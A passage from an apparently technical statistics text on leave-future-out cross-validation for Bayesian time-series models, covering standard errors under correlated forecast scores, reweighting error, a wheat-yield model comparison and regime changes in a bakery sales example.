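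The evidence behind this advice is fairly narrow. The simulated series were stationary, and the candidate models differed only in an outside predictor. The simulations therefore did not test a choice between two descriptions of a trend, where training on data from before and after the held-out points can hide the difference between the models. Joint K-fold scores are a good choice for stable series with competing predictors. If the models disagree about how the series will continue, or if the forecaster wants to know how accurate the forecasts will be, scores for forecasts made with past data only are more relevant.

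### How uncertain the score is

A single series often supplies few forecasts. With $L=26$, a year of weekly sales leaves 26 one-week forecasts, or six four-week forecasts that don't overlap. Leave-one-out has a guideline of about 100 observations, but nobody has established a similar one for leave-future-out. Bürkner and colleagues leave the question of how to measure the uncertainty of leave-future-out estimates to future research.

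For one-step forecasts, they suggest calculating the standard error as for leave-one-out, from the spread of the individual scores. If the model is right, its successive one-step errors are independent, which supports this choice. But a comparison usually includes at least one wrong model, and the score differences may then be correlated over time. The manual page *lfo*, for an R package that offers the method, calls its standard error a crude approximation because it ignores this correlation.

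At longer horizons, the overlap between successive forecasts adds correlation of its own. Suppose sales follow a random walk and the bakery forecasts four weeks ahead every week. Forecast errors one, two and three weeks apart share three, two and one of their four weekly steps, so their correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The log scores depend on the squared errors, whose correlations are the squares of these numbers. The variance of a total of $m$ scores with standard deviation $s$ is then approximately

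$$m\,s^2\big(1+2(0.5625+0.25+0.0625)\big)=2.75\,m\,s^2.$$

The ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.7. Bürkner and colleagues suggest computing it from every $M$th value, which they treat as independent. In this example, the average of every fourth score would have a standard error twice the ordinary one for all the scores. Keeping every forecast and correcting for the correlations is more precise, with a standard error 1.7 times the ordinary one, but the correlations are hard to estimate from a short record.

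The reweighting also adds computational error. All forecasts between two refits use the same draws, so their errors are correlated, as in leave-one-out by PSIS. The tests and trust rule of Vehtari and Bockting cover only models whose observations, or groups of observations, are conditionally independent, which excludes an ordinary autoregression. The available checks for leave-future-out are k-hat and a few extra exact refits at points between the refits the algorithm chose.

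Many parallel series help a model comparison less than their number suggests if their errors are correlated. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (Li, Kitsios and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-future-out to compare two models of national wheat yields, with records from 1961 to 2018. Both predict each year's change in yield from the two previous changes and from temperature. One assumes the same error variance for every country, and the other gives each country its own. Li and colleagues report that separate variances make the forecasts better calibrated and more accurate. They fit the models by sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that can reweight draws as data are added and so produce one-step scores along the way. Their likelihood treats the countries' errors as independent within a year. If a drought or a price shock hits many countries at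 once, the comparison is limited more by the number of years than by the number of country-years.

A change of regime causes a different problem, because some of the past forecasts were made under conditions that no longer hold. Leave-future-out includes the surprise of the competitor's opening, which lowers the bakery forecast's score by about 1.9 nats in week 27. A few such weeks can decide a comparison between two models, and the total does not show when the lead arose. A plot of the running sum of the score differences against time does. A steady climb shows an advantage that lasted through the record. A single jump followed by a flat line means that one model predicted better during one event, and the forecaster has to judge whether anything like it will happen again.
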